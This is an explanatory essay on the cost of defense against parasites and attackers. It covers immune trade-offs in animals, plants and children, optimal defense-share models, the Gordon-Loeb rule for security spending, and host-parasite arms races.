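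In a 2011 meta-analysis of selection experiments, van der Most and colleagues found that selecting poultry for faster growth weakened their immune responses, but selecting for stronger immune responses did not consistently slow growth. We would expect this asymmetry if immunity uses far fewer resources than growth. Suppose a chick puts 5 units of protein into immunity and 50 into growth. Moving 2 units from immunity to growth reduces immunity by 40%, while moving 2 units the other way reduces growth by only 4%, which is easy to miss. This explanation assumes that the two functions compete for the same resource, but breeding for growth could also weaken immunity by changing hormones.

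### Altering immune genes

Selective breeding changes many genes at once, including some that may have nothing to do with immunity, so changing a single gene gives a cleaner comparison.

Tian, Traw, Chen and colleagues (2003), in *Fitness costs of R-gene-mediated resistance in Arabidopsis thaliana*, studied a gene that lets thale cress, a small weed, recognize certain bacteria. In a field trial, plants with the gene produced about 9% fewer seeds than nearly identical plants without it. If the gene gave the plants any protection during the trial, that benefit offset part of the seed loss the gene caused, so the full loss was larger than the trial measured.

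Thale cress has roughly 150 genes of this family, and if each reduced seed production by that same 9%, a plant would produce less than a millionth of the seeds it would produce without them. Most of these genes must therefore reduce seed production by far less, or their effects must overlap. Multiplying the effect of one defense by the number of defenses can badly overestimate the total.

Researchers can also make an immune system more active than usual. In insects, a chain of signals called the Toll pathway switches on the production of proteins that kill microbes. Another protein, Cactus, suppresses this pathway. In *Mapping the functional form of the trade-off between infection resistance and reproductive fitness*, Critchlow, Prakash and colleagues (2024) injected flour beetles with RNA that partly silences the gene for Cactus, making the Toll pathway more active. They compared doses of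 0, 2.5, 25 and 250 nanograms to see how the benefits and harms changed with the dose.

Each added nanogram reduced the risk of dying from a bacterial infection by 0.69% on average, but raised the risk of death in uninfected beetles by 0.89%. Treated females lost weight and laid fewer eggs, although food was plentiful, and their guts became more likely to leak. The smallest dose caused most of the drop in egg-laying but improved survival of infection only modestly. Larger doses gave more protection with much smaller further drops in egg-laying, because the females were already laying few eggs. The curve that Critchlow and colleagues fitted to these results levels off at about three eggs per female and, at least with the rounded numbers in the published formula, rises without limit as protection approaches its normal level. It therefore describes the shape of the loss but can't be used to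 estimate how many eggs a female loses for a first small improvement in protection.

Critchlow and colleagues compare this with an earlier experiment on mosquitoes. Silencing a different immune regulator raised the mosquitoes' chance of surviving an infection by about 30% and reduced the number of eggs they laid by about 52%. They consider this a much better trade-off than the one in beetles, though laying half as many eggs is still a large loss.

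Immunity probably doesn't normally halve an insect's number of offspring, because an animal usually switches its immune response off. In normal flour beetles, the activity of the genes for microbe-killing proteins peaks within 4 to 12 hours of a challenge and returns to its usual level by 48 hours. In the treated beetles, the peak was about as high as in a real infection, but activity was already raised before any challenge, and for some of the genes it was still raised two days after one. The injection in effect turned the temporary burden of a response into a constant one. Some of the damage may have had a cause other than immunity, since Cactus also helps nerves control muscles in fruit flies, and the treated beetles became increasingly lethargic before they died.

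### Comparing individuals

In humans, researchers can only compare people who already differ, because they can't breed people for resistance or silence their immune genes and then count their children. Such comparisons are much harder to interpret than experiments.

Garcia, Blackwell and colleagues (2020), in *Evidence for height and immune function trade-offs among preadolescents*, measured immune cells in the blood of 344 Tsimane children aged from two months to eight years. Children with a T-cell count one standard deviation above average were about 0.37 standard deviations shorter than average for their age, after adjustment for age, sex, the mother's height and current respiratory illness. Children with more B cells, which make antibodies, were also shorter. There was no such link for natural killer cells, which are part of innate immunity.

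The link also held for T cells that had not yet met the microbe they recognize. This counts against the explanation that past infections both slowed growth and left immune cells behind. Garcia and colleagues take it as a sign that building up the defense itself uses resources that would otherwise go to growth. But they have data from only one visit per child, so the data cannot show that immune cells rose before growth slowed. When the researchers analyzed the age groups separately, they found the link only in children aged three and over. Younger children may get enough food and protection from breast milk to avoid this trade-off, or the group of 82 may have been too small to show the link.

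Garcia and colleagues found a stronger link in better-nourished children. They had expected a weaker one, because these children should have enough resources for both immunity and growth. Children who were light for their height were shorter, but had about as many immune cells as the others. Perhaps children in this environment maintain a minimum level of immunity whatever happens to their growth. The bumblebee feeding study mentions a similar case, in which severe food restriction did not affect the bees' ability to encapsulate a foreign object.

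Other comparisons fit the original expectation better. Thompson González, Freedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and constraints of cellular immune activity during development in an arboreal primate*, cite a study of Shuar children in which acute inflammation was associated with a 49% drop in growth over one week, but only in thinner children. Growth no longer differed over 3 or 20 months. In the 41 young blue monkeys they followed for eight months, higher immune activity in one urine sample was associated with less growth in lean mass by the next. This seems to be a trade-off over days or weeks, but over whole months the monkeys with higher immune activity were in better condition.

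A model that van Noordwijk and de Jong published in 1986 explains how such reversals arise. Suppose an animal acquires an amount of resources A, spends a fraction b on defense and puts the rest into reproduction:

defense = b × A

reproduction = (1 − b) × A

One animal acquires 100 units of resources and uses 10% of them, or 10 units, for defense, which leaves 90 for reproduction. Another acquires 120 and uses 12%, or 14.4 units, for defense, which leaves 105.6. The second animal has more for both, so a researcher who compared the two would see no trade-off, even though each unit that either animal uses for defense is one it can't use for reproduction.

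It does not take much inequality to produce this effect. If b and A vary independently, individuals with more defense also tend to reproduce more whenever

(σ / μ)² > v / (m × (1 − m) − v)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the resources acquired, and m and v are the mean and variance of the defense share. Take a mean share of 10% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. A standard deviation of just 7% in acquired resources is then enough to hide the trade-off. With a mean share of 50% and a standard deviation of 10 points, it would take about 20%. So the smaller the defense share, the more easily differences in wealth conceal its cost.

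Birds provide a good test of the model, although the evidence concerns reproduction and survival rather than immunity. Winder, Simons and Burke (2025), in *No evidence for a trade-off between reproduction and survival*, combined 58 results from experiments that changed the number of chicks in a nest with 20 from observations of natural differences. Parents that naturally laid more eggs survived better, but those made to raise extra chicks survived less well. Both effects were clear once Winder and colleagues expressed the change in number of offspring as a proportion of each species' usual clutch size.

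Despite the title, which refers to the trade-off's importance within a species, the experiments did find a trade-off. Each added egg reduced the odds that a parent survived the year by about 5%, with an interval from 13% lower to 4% higher. When Winder and colleagues projected this over a lifetime, birds that raised slightly more chicks than average generally had slightly higher lifetime reproductive success. The trade-off became serious only when the extra chicks pushed parents beyond the range normal for their species. Similarly, the beetles' genes never evolved to cope with a permanently active immune system.

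Differences in how well fed the animals were cannot explain the small average effect that Foo and colleagues found. The experimenters decided which animals to challenge, so both groups should have included well-fed and poorly fed animals. More likely, challenged animals with access to food eat more, as bumblebees do. Duration matters too, because the response to one injection usually lasts only a few hours or days. Under either explanation, a real trade-off could exist even though most experiments detect little of it.

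One result fits poorly with the explanation based on food. Animals from wild populations should often have less to spare than animals from cultured ones, yet the average effect was almost identical in the two groups. This is a weak test, because Foo and colleagues classified the animals by origin, not by how much food they had during the experiment. The direct manipulations of food in bees and flies deserve more weight.

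### Turning fitness costs into a defense share

A fitness cost can serve as a defense share if the budget is fitness, the study compares normal levels of defense with none, and the host is measured in the conditions where it normally lives. None of the figures above meets all three requirements, but some come closer than others.

| Finding | What it measures | Use as a defense share |
|---|---|---|
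| 9% lower reproductive output in challenged animals | Response cost during one period of breeding | Yes, after multiplying by how often breeding coincides with a response |
| 9% fewer seeds in thale cress | Net cost of one resistance gene | For that gene only |
| Survival at least halved in wasp-resistant flies with little food | Standing cost of extra resistance, in competition | Only after averaging over good and bad conditions |
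| Death rate up by 56 to 75% in starved bumblebees | Response cost with no food at all | No |
| 52% fewer eggs in mosquitoes, and the losses in beetles | Cost of disabling a control on immunity | No |
| Shorter Tsimane children with more T cells | A correlation | No |

The first figure is the most useful. If a third of an animal's breeding attempts coincide with an immune response, immune responses reduce its reproductive output by about 3% on average. Given the interval of 3 to 15%, the reduction could be from 1 to 5%. These estimates assume that an injection triggers a response about as strong and long as a natural infection does, and that the animal does not make up the lost offspring later.

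For the flies, the answer depends on how often food is scarce. The size of a lineage after many generations is a product, so the average has to be a geometric one. If resistance halves survival in one generation out of ten and makes no difference in the others, the average loss per generation is

1 − 0.5^(1/10) = 6.7%

If food is scarce in every second generation, the loss is 29%. This figure covers only the extra resistance. The comparison leaves out the loss from blood cells and other defenses, which the control flies also have.

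To measure the full standing cost, researchers would have to compare normal animals with animals that had no immune system, in a parasite-free environment with a natural food supply. Even then the result would be hard to interpret, because immune cells also help repair tissue. Animals without them might do worse for reasons unrelated to parasites, which could make the apparent cost of defense negative.

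## Calculating the best level of defense against a fixed threat

Measurements can show how much a host spends on defense, but not whether it would do better spending more or less. We need a model for that, one that compares what each unit of defense prevents with the resources it uses. The model below uses made-up numbers for illustration, and its threat stays the same however much the system spends.

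### A worked model

Suppose a system spends a share s of its budget on defense and uses the rest for production. Without defense, parasites would take a fraction h of what it produces. This is its exposure. Defense lowers that fraction to h × e^(−ks), where k is the effectiveness of the defense. The output that the system keeps is

W(s) = (1 − s) × (1 − h × e^(−ks))

and the total burden is 1 − W. If k is 20, spending 3.5% of the budget on defense halves the fraction that parasites take, and another 3.5% halves it again. Each step uses the same amount but prevents only about half as much loss as the one before, so at some point another step is no longer worth taking.

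At the best share, the last unit of defense prevents exactly as much loss as it costs. Moving a small unit of the budget from production to defense costs the system 1 − h × e^(−ks), the part of that unit's output it would have kept. The move prevents losses of (1 − s) × h × k × e^(−ks). The two are equal when

e^(ks) = h × (1 + k × (1 − s))

or, solved for the s on the left,

s = ln(h × (1 + k × (1 − s))) / k

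The share still appears on both sides of the equation, but you can find it in a few rounds by putting a guess into the right-hand side and using each result as the next guess. With h = 0.5 and k = 20, a first guess of zero gives 11.8%. Putting in 11.8% gives 11.2%, and after that the answer hardly changes.

| Effectiveness (k) | Spending that halves the fraction taken | Best share if h = 0.5 | Total burden if h = 0.5 | Best share if h = 1 | Total burden if h = 1 |
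|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.7% | 4% | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| 20 | 3.5% | 11% | 16% | 14% | 19% |
| 5 | 14% | 19% | 35% | 30% | 46% |
| 2 | 35% | 15% | 46% | 40% | 67% |
| 1 | 69% | 0% | 50% | 44% | 80% |

When parasites would take half of an undefended system's output, the best share of the budget to spend on defense first rises as defense becomes less effective, peaks just below 19% when effectiveness (k) is about 4, and then falls. When k is 1 or less, the system does best to spend nothing on defense and lose half its output. Moving the first 1% of the budget to defense would reduce output by 1%, but parasites would have taken half of that anyway. The system would therefore give up 0.5% of its output to prevent losses of at most 0.5%.

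A low share can therefore mean that defense works very well or that it barely works. The best share is 4% both when k is 100 and when k is 1.14, but the total burden is 5% in the first case and 50% in the second. Both systems spend the right amount, unlike the village that cut its spending on cats, which had a low share because it spent too little. Even the best share does not show how well a system is doing, so the defense share has to be reported together with the total burden.

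This ambiguity disappears if an undefended system would lose everything (h = 1). The best share then keeps rising as defense becomes less effective, but never passes 50%. This follows from the equation for the best share, because e^(ks) is always at least 1 + ks. With h = 1, that means 1 + k × (1 − s) is at least 1 + ks, so s can be at most one half. The total burden can still be high despite this limit on spending. At an effectiveness of 1, the system spends only 44% of its budget on defense but has a total burden of 80%.

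People are probably closer to this case, since a person with no immune defenses would soon die of infection. With h = 1, a best share of 7% implies an effectiveness of about 57 and a total burden of about 9%. That burden is low, but the estimate assumes that 7% of resting energy is equivalent to 7% of fitness and that evolution has found the best share, and neither is certain.

Exposure affects the best share much less when defense is effective. At k = 20, doubling the exposure from 0.5 to 1 raises the best share only from 11% to 14%, because offsetting it takes one more halving of the fraction taken, which requires only 3.5% of the budget. At k = 2, a halving requires 35% of the budget, and the same doubling raises the best share from 15% to 40%. It is also hard to tell from the remaining losses how dangerous the parasites are. At the best share, parasites take a fraction 1 / (1 + k × (1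 − s)) of output. Exposure affects this fraction only through s, so at k = 20 parasites take between 5 and 6% of output whether an undefended system would lose half its output or all of it.

Errors in choosing the share add fairly little to the total burden. With h = 0.5 and k = 20, a system that spends half the best amount has a total burden of 21% instead of 16%, and one that spends twice the best amount has a burden of 23%. Natural selection or a manager might therefore leave a share some way from its best value for a long time, so a measured share may not be close to the best one.

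The model leaves out the damage that defense does to the system it protects. Zuk and Stoehr (2002), in *Immune Defense and Host Life History*, note that the strongest possible immune defense is not necessarily the best, because of the risk of autoimmunity. If this damage grows with spending, the best share to spend on defense is lower than the table shows.

The exponential curve is also an assumption, and biologists have little data to test it. Critchlow and colleagues point out that earlier studies usually compared a normal immune gene with one disrupted as much as possible. That comparison gives only two points, too few to show the shape of a curve. Their own beetle experiment used several doses, but the effects covered a narrow range. The smallest dose reduced the target gene's activity by 25% on average, and a dose a hundred times as large reduced it by only 35%, though the measurements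 were noisy.

### Defense that waits for an attack

In the worked model, the system spends resources on defense all the time. Whether it would do better to defend itself only when attacked depends on how often attacks come.

Suppose an always-on defense uses 5% of the budget. A triggered defense uses 1% to stay ready. During an attack it uses another 10%, and the parasite does damage worth 10% before the response takes effect. If the system is under attack for a fraction p of the time, the triggered defense costs on average

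1% + p × 20%

This is less than 5% if attacks take up less than a fifth of the time. Tiffin (2006) summarizes more elaborate models as also favoring triggered defenses when defense takes a lot of resources or attack is unlikely.

The damage during the delay depends heavily on how fast the parasite multiplies. A microbe that doubles every six hours is 16 times as numerous after one day and 4,096 times as numerous after three. Shudo and Iwasa (2001), in *Inducible defense against pathogens and parasites*, model a host with two possible responses that differ in speed, effectiveness and self-damage. The host minimizes the sum of the harm from its own defenses and the harm from the pathogen, which is proportional to the number of pathogens added up over time. They prove that a single combination is always best, whether that is the early response alone, the late one alone or both. The host should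 rely more on the faster response when the pathogen grows quickly, the infection starts with many pathogens, or the slower response is much slower.

The best kind of immunity also depends on how often a threat appears and how long it stays. *Diversity of immune strategies explained by adaptation to pathogen statistics* (Mayer, Mora and colleagues, 2016) models a pathogen that has a fixed chance of appearing and a fixed chance of disappearing from one generation to the next. If these chances are 10% and 40%, the pathogen is present in a fifth of generations and stays for an average of 2.5 generations at a time. The best strategy is the one whose users multiply fastest in the long run.

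For pathogens that come and go quickly, the best strategy depends mostly on how common they are. Against rare pathogens, hosts should maintain as little defense as possible in advance and respond on infection, as the vertebrate adaptive immune system does when it multiplies the few cells that recognize a new microbe. Against common ones, hosts should keep full protection running, like the innate defenses that recognize widespread bacterial molecules. Against those in between, hosts should maintain a moderate defense. With the costs Mayer and colleagues used for their main results, and if all offspring inherit the defense, the best strategy shifts from minimal to moderate defense when the pathogen is present in about 38% of generations, and from moderate to full defense at about 71%.

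These thresholds are not literal predictions. With the same costs, an infection reduces an unprotected host's offspring by 95% and always-on protection reduces them by 63%, far more than the 9% loss of seeds measured for a resistance gene in thale cress. The pattern is more reliable than the numbers, since Mayer and colleagues found similar results with other costs.

The best strategy changes again when a pathogen stays for many generations, as a virus can for bacteria. If the pathogen is common, some bacteria should switch protection on or off at random, so that part of the population is always protected. If it is rare, they should gain protection through contact with the pathogen and pass it on to their offspring. Bacteria do this with CRISPR, which stores pieces of viral DNA.

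The model also helps explain why a person's standing cost can be large even though much of human immunity is triggered. Mayer and colleagues observe that adaptive immunity requires machinery, but once that machinery exists, protection against each further pathogen adds almost nothing to the standing cost. The machinery may be worth having because there are so many pathogens, even if a person never meets most of them.

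### Lifespan and the defenses of others

*The evolutionary economics of immunity* (Van Boven and Weissing, 2004) finds that longer-lived species should sometimes invest less in immunity, even though they have more future to protect. The paper combines an epidemic model with a search for evolutionarily stable investment, a level that no mutant with a different level can displace once the whole population has it. In the model, immunity can make hosts less likely to catch a disease, reduce the harm it does or shorten the infection, but it reduces fertility or longevity.

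The effect of lifespan on the best level of defense can depend on what infection does to the host. If a host faces the same risk of infection every year and uses the same resources every year to maintain its defenses, a longer life increases both totals in proportion, so the best share of resources to devote to defense stays the same. If one infection leaves the host immune for life, a long-lived host suffers the disease only once but must maintain its defenses every year, which favors less defense. If infection usually kills, a long-lived host loses more years of life when infected, which favors more defense.

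Van Boven and Weissing also found that, depending on where they start, one population may evolve to invest very heavily in immunity and another to invest almost nothing. Tolerance could produce such a split, because the parasites it allows to spread make tolerance more valuable. Two similar species observed in the field could therefore have very different defense shares and both be at a stable point.

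In their model, evolution minimizes infection only under special circumstances. Computer networks have a similar problem. *Coordination in Network Security Games* (Lelarge, 2012) models owners whose machines can infect one another. Each owner who buys protection also makes others safer, but ignores that benefit when deciding how much to spend, so investment is always inefficient for the network as a whole. The best share for one member of a group to spend on defense can therefore differ from the share that is best for everyone.

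### The 37% rule for security spending

The best-known limit on defense spending comes from the economics of computer security. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) consider a firm that wants to protect a set of information, such as its customer list. Without more security, the firm's expected loss E is the chance of an attack times the chance that it succeeds times the damage. The firm chooses the spending z that minimizes the sum of z and the remaining expected loss. For two broad families of curves relating spending to the chance of a breach, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best z never exceeds E / e, or about 37% of E.

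The exponential curve shows where this number comes from. If k now measures effectiveness per dollar, the firm minimizes

E × e^(−kz) + z

The best spending satisfies e^(kz) = k × E, so as a fraction of the expected loss it is

z / E = ln(kE) / (kE)

The best level of spending, as a share of the expected loss, is zero when kE = 1, rises to 1 / e when kE = e, and then falls. At the peak, the firm spends 37% of the expected loss and still loses another 37%. It should spend 23% when kE is 10 and only 5% when kE is 100. The curve has the same hump as the worked model with an exposure of 0.5.

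The limit can be lower for Gordon and Loeb's other family. In its simplest version, where the chance of a breach is inversely proportional to 1 plus a multiple of spending, the best investment never exceeds 25% of the expected loss.

Their exponential family also includes cases where defense isn't worth the money, because spending becomes almost useless as a successful attack becomes nearly certain. In one example with a potential loss of $400,000, spending is worthwhile only if the chance that an attack succeeds is between about 10 and 70%. Below that range the information is safe enough already, and above it protection prevents too little loss to justify the spending. Gordon and Loeb give the example of a firm trying to keep secret that it wants to sell a business unit. So many people may leak the news that even modest secrecy could be too expensive.

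The 37% is a share of the expected loss, not of the firm's budget. A firm that expects to lose 2% of its revenue to breaches should spend at most 0.74% of revenue on additional security. The figure excludes protection the firm already has, because Gordon and Loeb define z as spending beyond existing measures. A new firm that must first pay for basic systems may have to spend more.

The rule does not carry over exactly to the worked model either. With an exposure of 0.5 and an effectiveness of 4, the best level of defense is 18.8% of the budget, or nearly 38% of the loss without defense. With an exposure of 1, it can approach 50% of that loss. In Gordon and Loeb's model, the amount at risk is the same whatever the firm spends on security, but in the worked model, resources moved to defense would otherwise have gone into output that parasites could take, so the system gives up less by moving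 them.

Gordon and Loeb also assume that the firm decides once, cannot make attacks less likely, and cares only about average results, so losing $50 for sure is no better or worse for it than an even chance of losing $100. They assume that each additional dollar reduces the chance of a breach, but by less than the dollar before. They exclude catastrophic losses, which a firm would sensibly pay more to avoid than the average loss suggests, so their rule cannot be used to calculate how much a state or a civilization should spend to avoid its own destruction.

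Gordon and Loeb left open whether the 37% limit holds for all curves that meet their conditions. Willemson showed in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* that it does not, by constructing curves that meet the conditions but for which the best amount to spend is as high as 50% of the expected loss. If the curve's second derivative need not be continuous, the best amount can be arbitrarily close to 100%. In these extreme cases, the chance of a breach falls in nearly a straight line as spending rises, until it reaches almost zero. Suppose a firm expects to lose $100, full protection costs $95, and each dollar spent removes the same amount of risk. The firm should buy full protection, for a net gain of $5, because half the protection would prevent $50 of losses for $47.50, a net gain of only $2.50. Willemson credits the first counterexamples to Kjell Hausken, who changed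 the original conditions more, for instance by using curves on which the first dollars spent reduce the risk only slightly.

Lelarge found a general condition under which the 37% limit holds. As spending rises, the logarithm of the breach probability must fall at a constant or slowing rate. Independent layers of protection meet this condition. Each layer stops a certain fraction of the attacks that get through the others, so the fractions that get through multiply. A sensible buyer starts with the layers that stop the most for their price, so each halving of the risk is at least as expensive as the one before. *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a later account of the model, acknowledges that the 37% rule can fail when Lelarge's assumptions do not hold.

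How often the condition holds in practice is an empirical question, and Willemson notes there is no reason to assume Gordon and Loeb's curves match any real case. Layers are often not independent. If the same stolen password opens the firewall, the mail server and the backups, three layers protect little better than one. And if a defense works only once it is complete, as a wall does, the first dollars spent on it achieve nothing. The 37% rule is a reasonable guide for a firm adding one more measure to many, but it doesn't apply to every defended system.

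Firms can also adjust their spending as attacks come in, much as a host triggers its immune response. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) simulates a firm that faces about 60 attacks a year and would lose about $390,000 a year without further investment. Each attack makes another more likely for a few weeks, as happens after attackers discover a flaw. The best flexible policy yields a net benefit 15% higher than the best constant rate of spending if the firm starts with little security, but less than 3% higher if it starts with a lot. The advantage grows when attacks are more frequent.

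In the same simulation, a firm should invest less when its security measures go out of date quickly, because each dollar buys protection for a shorter time. This resembles the lower rows of the table for h = 0.5, where less effective defense leads to a smaller share and a heavier burden.

### An attacker who responds

In all these models, attacks may become more or less frequent, but the attacker never changes tactics in response to the defense. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (Ebel and Mitra, 2022) adds an attacker who sees how well the system is defended and chooses how many attempts to make.

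In one of Ebel and Mitra's examples, a breach would cost the defender 10 units and earn the attacker 10. Each attempt costs the attacker 1 unit and succeeds 75% of the time if the defender spends nothing. If there were only one attempt, the best level of spending under Gordon and Loeb's method would be 1.7 units. But an attacker who can try repeatedly would still have a 69% chance of succeeding, and the defender's expected total cost would be 8.6 units. Under Ebel and Mitra's formulas, the defender should instead spend 6.9 units, which lowers the success rate of each attempt to just under 10%. Attacking is then no longer profitable, so the attacker gives up. The defender loses nothing beyond its spending, which is 69% of the potential loss, nearly twice the 37% limit.

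## Adding a parasite that evolves

Ebel and Mitra's attacker chooses how often to attack, but every attack works the same way. Real parasites also evolve ways past a defense, which lowers its effectiveness, k in the worked model. A host whose parasites adapt may do best to spend more on defense, or to stop defending itself if the defense barely works. It can also switch to a defense that the parasites have not met, which raises k again.

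In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen noticed that old groups of organisms were about as likely to die out as young ones. If species became steadily better suited to their surroundings, the old groups should have been safer. Van Valen proposed that the surroundings keep getting worse, because an improvement in one species harms its competitors, its prey or its hosts. He named the idea after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run as fast as she can to stay where she is. A host may constantly improve its defenses and still lose as much to parasites as before. But its defense share can stay the same indefinitely if each new defense uses no more resources than the one it replaces.

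Selection may also be stronger on one side. Richard Dawkins and John Krebs argued in 1979 that a rabbit that loses a race with a fox loses its life, while a fox that loses the race only misses a dinner, so selection for speed should be stronger in rabbits. They called this the life-dinner principle. With parasites, selection is often stronger on the parasite than on the defender. Every young cuckoo has to fool a host bird to survive, whereas many host birds never have a cuckoo's egg in their nest. Parasites also usually evolve faster than their hosts, which Rauw gives as one reason no perfect defense has evolved. But a host does not keep falling behind forever, because selection for defense becomes stronger as parasites become more common.

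### Why hosts settle for partial defense

*The Evolution of Costly Resistance in Host-Parasite Systems* (Boots and Haraguchi, 1999) models a host population that evolves while the parasite stays the same. The population has many strains, each with a growth rate r and a transmission rate β, which measures how easily the strain catches the disease. More resistant strains have a lower β but grow more slowly. Infected hosts never recover or reproduce, as in many viral diseases of insect larvae.

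Suppose that everyone belongs to one strain and a more resistant mutant appears, with rates r₂ and β₂. The mutant spreads if

r − r₂ < (β − β₂) × Y

where Y is the density of infected hosts. The left side is the growth that the mutant gives up, and the right side is the infection that it avoids. Resistance is therefore worth more when there are more infected hosts around.

The table below is calculated from one of Boots and Haraguchi's examples, in which r = 2 − 1 / (2 × (β + 0.2)). A further small increase in resistance gives a net benefit as long as Y exceeds the number in the last column.

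| Transmission rate (β) | Growth rate (r) | Density of infected hosts (Y) | Fraction infected | Growth lost per unit of β avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.58 | 1.46 | 59% | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.29 | 2.16 | 52% | 1.02 |
| 0.263 | 0.92 | 2.33 | 38% | 2.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 2.00 | 29% | 3.13 |
| 0.15 | 0.57 | 1.19 | 15% | 4.08 |

The two columns are equal at a transmission rate (β) of 0.263, and evolution stops there. These hosts grow 42% more slowly than the strain in the first row, and 38% of them still carry the disease. The parasite would die out if β fell to about 0.12, but no mutant gains by lowering it that far. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show how a population can give up much of its growth for defense without getting rid of its parasites.

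In this example, further resistance becomes less worthwhile mainly because each step burdens the host more than the last, at least until near the point where evolution stops. Biologists often explain partial defense by saying that infection becomes rarer as resistance spreads, so further resistance brings less benefit. The infected fraction does fall from the start here, but the density of infected hosts, which is what matters to a mutant, rises at first because resistant hosts survive in larger numbers. It starts to fall only near the point where evolution stops.

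The outcome depends on whether each increase in resistance takes more or fewer resources than the last. Boots and Haraguchi give the example of an insect that keeps pathogens out with a thicker gut wall. Each added layer probably takes more material than the last, so the hosts settle at one intermediate level of resistance. Other defenses take most of their resources at the start, and further protection then requires little extra. Hosts then evolve to be as resistant as they can or not resistant at all, or the population becomes a mixture of the two. An average defense share of 10% could therefore describe a population in which half the hosts spend 20% and half spend nothing.

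The model also predicts less resistance to deadlier parasites. They kill their hosts so quickly that few infected hosts are alive at any moment, so a fast-growing susceptible strain does better than a slow-growing resistant one. A low defense share in nature is therefore weak evidence that the parasites are mild. In the worked model, by contrast, greater exposure never lowers the best share, because the danger does not depend on how many infected hosts are alive.

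Tolerance affects parasites differently. In *Three Mechanisms of Host Resistance to Microparasites*, Boots and Bowers (1999) compared hosts that avoid infection, hosts that recover faster and hosts that survive longer once infected. Surviving longer is a form of tolerance. It also gives the host more time to pass on the parasite, so infection becomes more common and tolerance more valuable. Rauw reports that, in theory, genes for tolerance should spread through the whole population, while genes for resistance should not.

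*Maintenance of host variation in tolerance to pathogens and parasites* (2008) adds that this applies only to tolerance that keeps infected hosts alive. Tolerance that protects their fertility neither helps nor harms the parasite, so tolerant and intolerant hosts can coexist. A 2026 study of guppies in Trinidad, *Pace of life predicts parasite resistance and fecundity tolerance*, is consistent with the theory. Whether the fish lived fast or slowly predicted their resistance and how well they protected their fertility, but not how well they survived infection. If all guppies have evolved similar tolerance of the kind that keeps them alive, there would be little variation to predict, although a study can miss a link for many other reasons.

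A tolerant population can end up having to repair damage indefinitely, because its parasites never become rare. But a parasite gains little by evolving a way around a defense that does not reduce its numbers. Tolerance may therefore keep the total burden steady where resistance would start an arms race.

### Escalation, cycling and escape

Bacteria and the viruses that infect them, called phages, reproduce quickly enough for researchers to watch both sides evolve. *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes* defines one cycle of this arms race as bacteria evolving resistance and phages then evolving to overcome it. In many early experiments, which used *Escherichia coli*, the arms race ended after 0.5 to 1.5 cycles, when bacteria appeared that the phages could not evolve to infect. These bacteria had usually changed a surface molecule, like Lenski's T4-resistant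 mutants. Lenski and Bruce Levin concluded that bacteria have an inherent advantage, because many different mutations can alter or remove such a molecule, while few can help a phage attach again.

*What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?* notes that in many experiments with a continuous supply of food, the bacteria became about as numerous as they were without phages, and the phages persisted at low numbers. Probably a few susceptible bacteria survived because they grew faster than resistant ones, and the phages lived on those. The bacteria kept a constant defense and suffered only small losses. The review questions whether such results count as coevolution.

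In 2002 Angus Buckling and Paul Rainey reported an arms race that lasted much longer. They grew *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a common soil bacterium, together with a phage for about 400 bacterial generations, regularly moving a small sample into fresh food. They also froze samples so they could later expose bacteria from one point in the experiment to phages from other points. Bacteria generally resisted earlier phages but not later ones. Over time, the bacteria became resistant to a wider range of phages, and the phages infected a wider range of bacteria.

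*Host-parasite coevolutionary arms races give way to fluctuating selection* (2011) combined such tests in the same bacterium and phage with data on a phage gene involved in infection. Resistance and infectivity increased more slowly as coevolution continued, probably because broader resistance and infectivity reduced fitness more in other ways. Meanwhile, selection continued to favor first one type of bacterium or phage and then another, and this cycling became more important with time.

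Whether hosts keep their old defenses makes a large difference to the defense share. Suppose each defense reduces fitness by 2%. If the bacteria keep every defense they have ever evolved, their fitness after n cycles is

0.98ⁿ

which is down to half after about 34 cycles. If they keep only the five that work against current phages, they lose about 10% however many cycles pass. The costs of real defenses may overlap, as those of resistance genes in thale cress probably do, so the first figure is too pessimistic. But old defenses can't accumulate forever unless they become almost free. A 2025 review, *Phage therapy for Klebsiella pneumoniae*, expects a continuing arms race to become so costly that either the bacteria or the phages die out.

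Cycling seems to be common outside the laboratory. Gómez and colleagues released marked bacteria into soil and recovered them later. The bacteria resisted phages from their own time better than phages from the past or the future, whereas in an arms race they should have resisted past phages best. They had apparently lost some old defenses, and Gómez and colleagues suggest this happened because high resistance reduces fitness in soil. *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales* describes similar results from horse chestnut leaves, where phages infected bacteria from the recent past best and were less likely to infect those from four months earlier.

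Food supply may explain part of the difference from the laboratory. When Lopez Pascua, Hall and colleagues, in *Higher resources decrease fluctuating selection during host–parasite coevolution*, gave bacteria and phages more nutrients, coevolution shifted from cycling toward escalation. Escalating resistance does not necessarily require a larger share of the host's resources, because the same level of resistance may take a smaller share of a larger supply. None of these experiments measured that share directly.

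Cycling does not guarantee a steady defense share either. In the mathematical model of *Epistatic Interactions Alter Dynamics of Multilocus Gene-for-Gene Coevolution*, hosts collect resistance genes and parasites collect genes that overcome them. When resistance greatly reduces fitness, hosts evolve none, and the parasites then need no genes to overcome it. When the genes on both sides reduce fitness only slightly, hosts and parasites repeatedly accumulate them and then rapidly lose them, so a host's defense share would alternate between high and low. In the *Pseudomonas* experiments, however, selection seems to have replaced host types with others of similarly broad resistance, which would keep the share fairly level.

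The best-known example of extreme escalation is between a predator and its prey. Rough-skinned newts in western North America contain tetrodotoxin, the poison found in pufferfish, and in some places a single newt has enough to kill several people. Common garter snakes can eat them because mutations have changed the proteins that the poison normally blocks. Hanifin, Brodie and Brodie (2008), in *Phenotypic Mismatches Reveal Escape from Arms-Race Coevolution*, compared the newts' toxicity with the snakes' resistance across the area where both live. At more than a third of the sites, the two were so badly matched that neither species could still be driving the other's evolution. The snakes at these sites had enough resistance to eat even the most poisonous local newts.

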